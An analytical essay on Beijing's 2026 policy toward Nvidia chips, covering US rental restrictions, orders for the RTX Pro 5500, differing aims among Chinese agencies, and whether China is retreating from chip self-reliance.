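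Officials in Beijing had reason to worry that Washington wanted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on chip rental. In May the Commerce Department restated its licence requirement for shipments to Chinese-owned businesses abroad. That summer Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said publicly that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network.

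There is less evidence that anyone expected a rule on rentals so soon. Chinese companies had signed rental contracts lasting several years and worth billions of dollars, according to EconoTimes. On 10 November an AFP explainer quoted Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, as saying that American controls restrict "where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". Three days later, investors feared that Washington might tighten the rules on remote use, but Jensen Huang had just resigned, which changed their expectations. The research firm Gavekal Dragonomics still thought that tougher controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment could come by the end of the year, according to China Money Network. Washington announced the rental rule the following Monday.

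Some companies may have expected trouble earlier. They were scrambling to secure overseas computing capacity even before the November restrictions, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues. A company that feared a ban might sign contracts quickly, hoping Washington would exempt existing customers. But a company that was short of chips might equally do so without worrying about a ban. The risk was foreseeable by September, but it isn't clear that Beijing considered it urgent.

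The RTX Pro 5500 is also a poor replacement for rented chips, which companies used largely for training. At the supply rate planned in September, Nvidia would take almost 20 months to deliver enough cards to match the rented capacity projected for the end of 2026. The H200s were better suited to training, but Beijing had not allowed them into China by early November.

Hedging better explains the companies' behaviour. ByteDance or Tencent could order cards in case it lost access to some of the chips it rents, even if the ministry had approved the purchases for another reason.

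### Different agencies, different aims

The internet regulator blocked the RTX Pro 6000D, the state planning agency handled H200 approvals, and the industry ministry encouraged purchases of the RTX Pro 5500. Beijing's decisions may depend on which agency is in charge, since the agencies have different jobs. The internet regulator polices online content, data and cybersecurity, so it has more reason to worry about hidden functions in foreign chips. The industry ministry is responsible for the growth of Chinese technology companies, including chipmakers and the companies that use chips.

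EconoTimes cites a New York Times report that the Ministry of State Security had helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years, through a unit that answered directly to the minister. If that is right, one part of the government was helping to bring Nvidia chips into China while another was telling companies to cancel their orders.

Smith sees more coordination. Sellers in Shenzhen openly advertise restricted Nvidia servers, and universities have bought some through official procurement contracts. Smith finds it hard to believe that these sales happen against the Party's wishes. Beijing could have discouraged open purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers while quietly obtaining powerful chips for the companies that needed them most. The same facts fit either a divided government or a united government whose private policy differs from its public position.

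A standing disagreement between the industry ministry and the internet regulator can't explain why the ministry changed its own approach. In 2025 the ministry joined other regulators in asking companies to justify their purchases of Nvidia's H20. A year later it told companies that it intended to approve a different Nvidia product. Twelve days before the story appeared, the ministry had also published an electronics plan that promoted Chinese substitutes for imports.

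New information is a simpler explanation for that change. In 2025, regulators asked companies including Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and the search company Baidu to compare their chips with Nvidia's, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China* (Bishop, 2025). All four design chips, so they had an interest in giving a favourable answer. The comparison was also about quality, and a chip can match Nvidia's without being available in large numbers. By September 2026 the pressing problem was quantity, and Huawei admitted that it couldn't meet demand.

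Agencies may still disagree over how to carry out the decision. The planning agency could insist on approving each purchase, or the internet regulator could raise security objections. By early December no report had described either agency opposing the RTX Pro 5500. If one of them blocks deliveries in 2027 after the ministry has approved them, the evidence that the government is divided will be much stronger.

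### Is Beijing retreating from self-reliance?

Most analysts of China's Nvidia policy think Beijing still wants to replace foreign chips. They disagree about how much American chips can delay this replacement and whether the United States should sell them.

Jimmy Goodrich of RAND, an American research institute, told The Wall Street Journal that China wanted the best chips and domestic chips at the same time, and that those goals were "in conflict with one another". He was discussing the H20, before the RTX Pro 5500 existed. *Back to the Future*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that sells its analysis to businesses and investors, argued that the Trump administration's hope of keeping China hooked on American AI technology did not fit Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Neither argument addresses whether Beijing would make temporary exceptions, but both suggest it would keep supporting Chinese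 chips while making them.

Commentators in China and elsewhere in Asia also see little sign of retreat. Poe Zhao, who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told AFP that Nvidia's chips still make advanced AI work faster and easier but "are no longer the only path". Zhao added that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering, which is a reason to keep buying Nvidia's. Kok and colleagues reported that Tan Kong Yam, an emeritus professor of economics in Singapore, thought the most important lesson of Huang's resignation and return was that China could not depend on the goodwill of individual American executives.

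Chinese experts in the state-run Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) said that American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips. This argument serves Beijing by making export controls look self-defeating. Nvidia makes much the same argument because it wants to sell more chips, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. However, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to move some of their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers, which does support the argument.

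No prominent analyst appears to have described the September signal as a lasting retreat from self-reliance. The best case for that view would start with the scale of the orders. Beijing rejected an Nvidia workstation card in 2025, but a year later it encouraged companies to buy another, and they ordered it by the million. The cards would help to keep Chinese programmers using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, for years. If officials approved each new Nvidia card in the same way, Chinese chipmakers might never win back customers who had got used to CUDA.

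But Beijing kept other policies that a lasting retreat should have changed. State-funded data centres still had to use Chinese AI chips, and the government's planned national network of data centres still required Chinese companies to supply at least 80% of the core technology. Officials encouraged the purchases privately and have not published a rule that guarantees companies access to Nvidia products. They can therefore withdraw their encouragement without a public announcement, which fits a temporary exception much better than a new policy.
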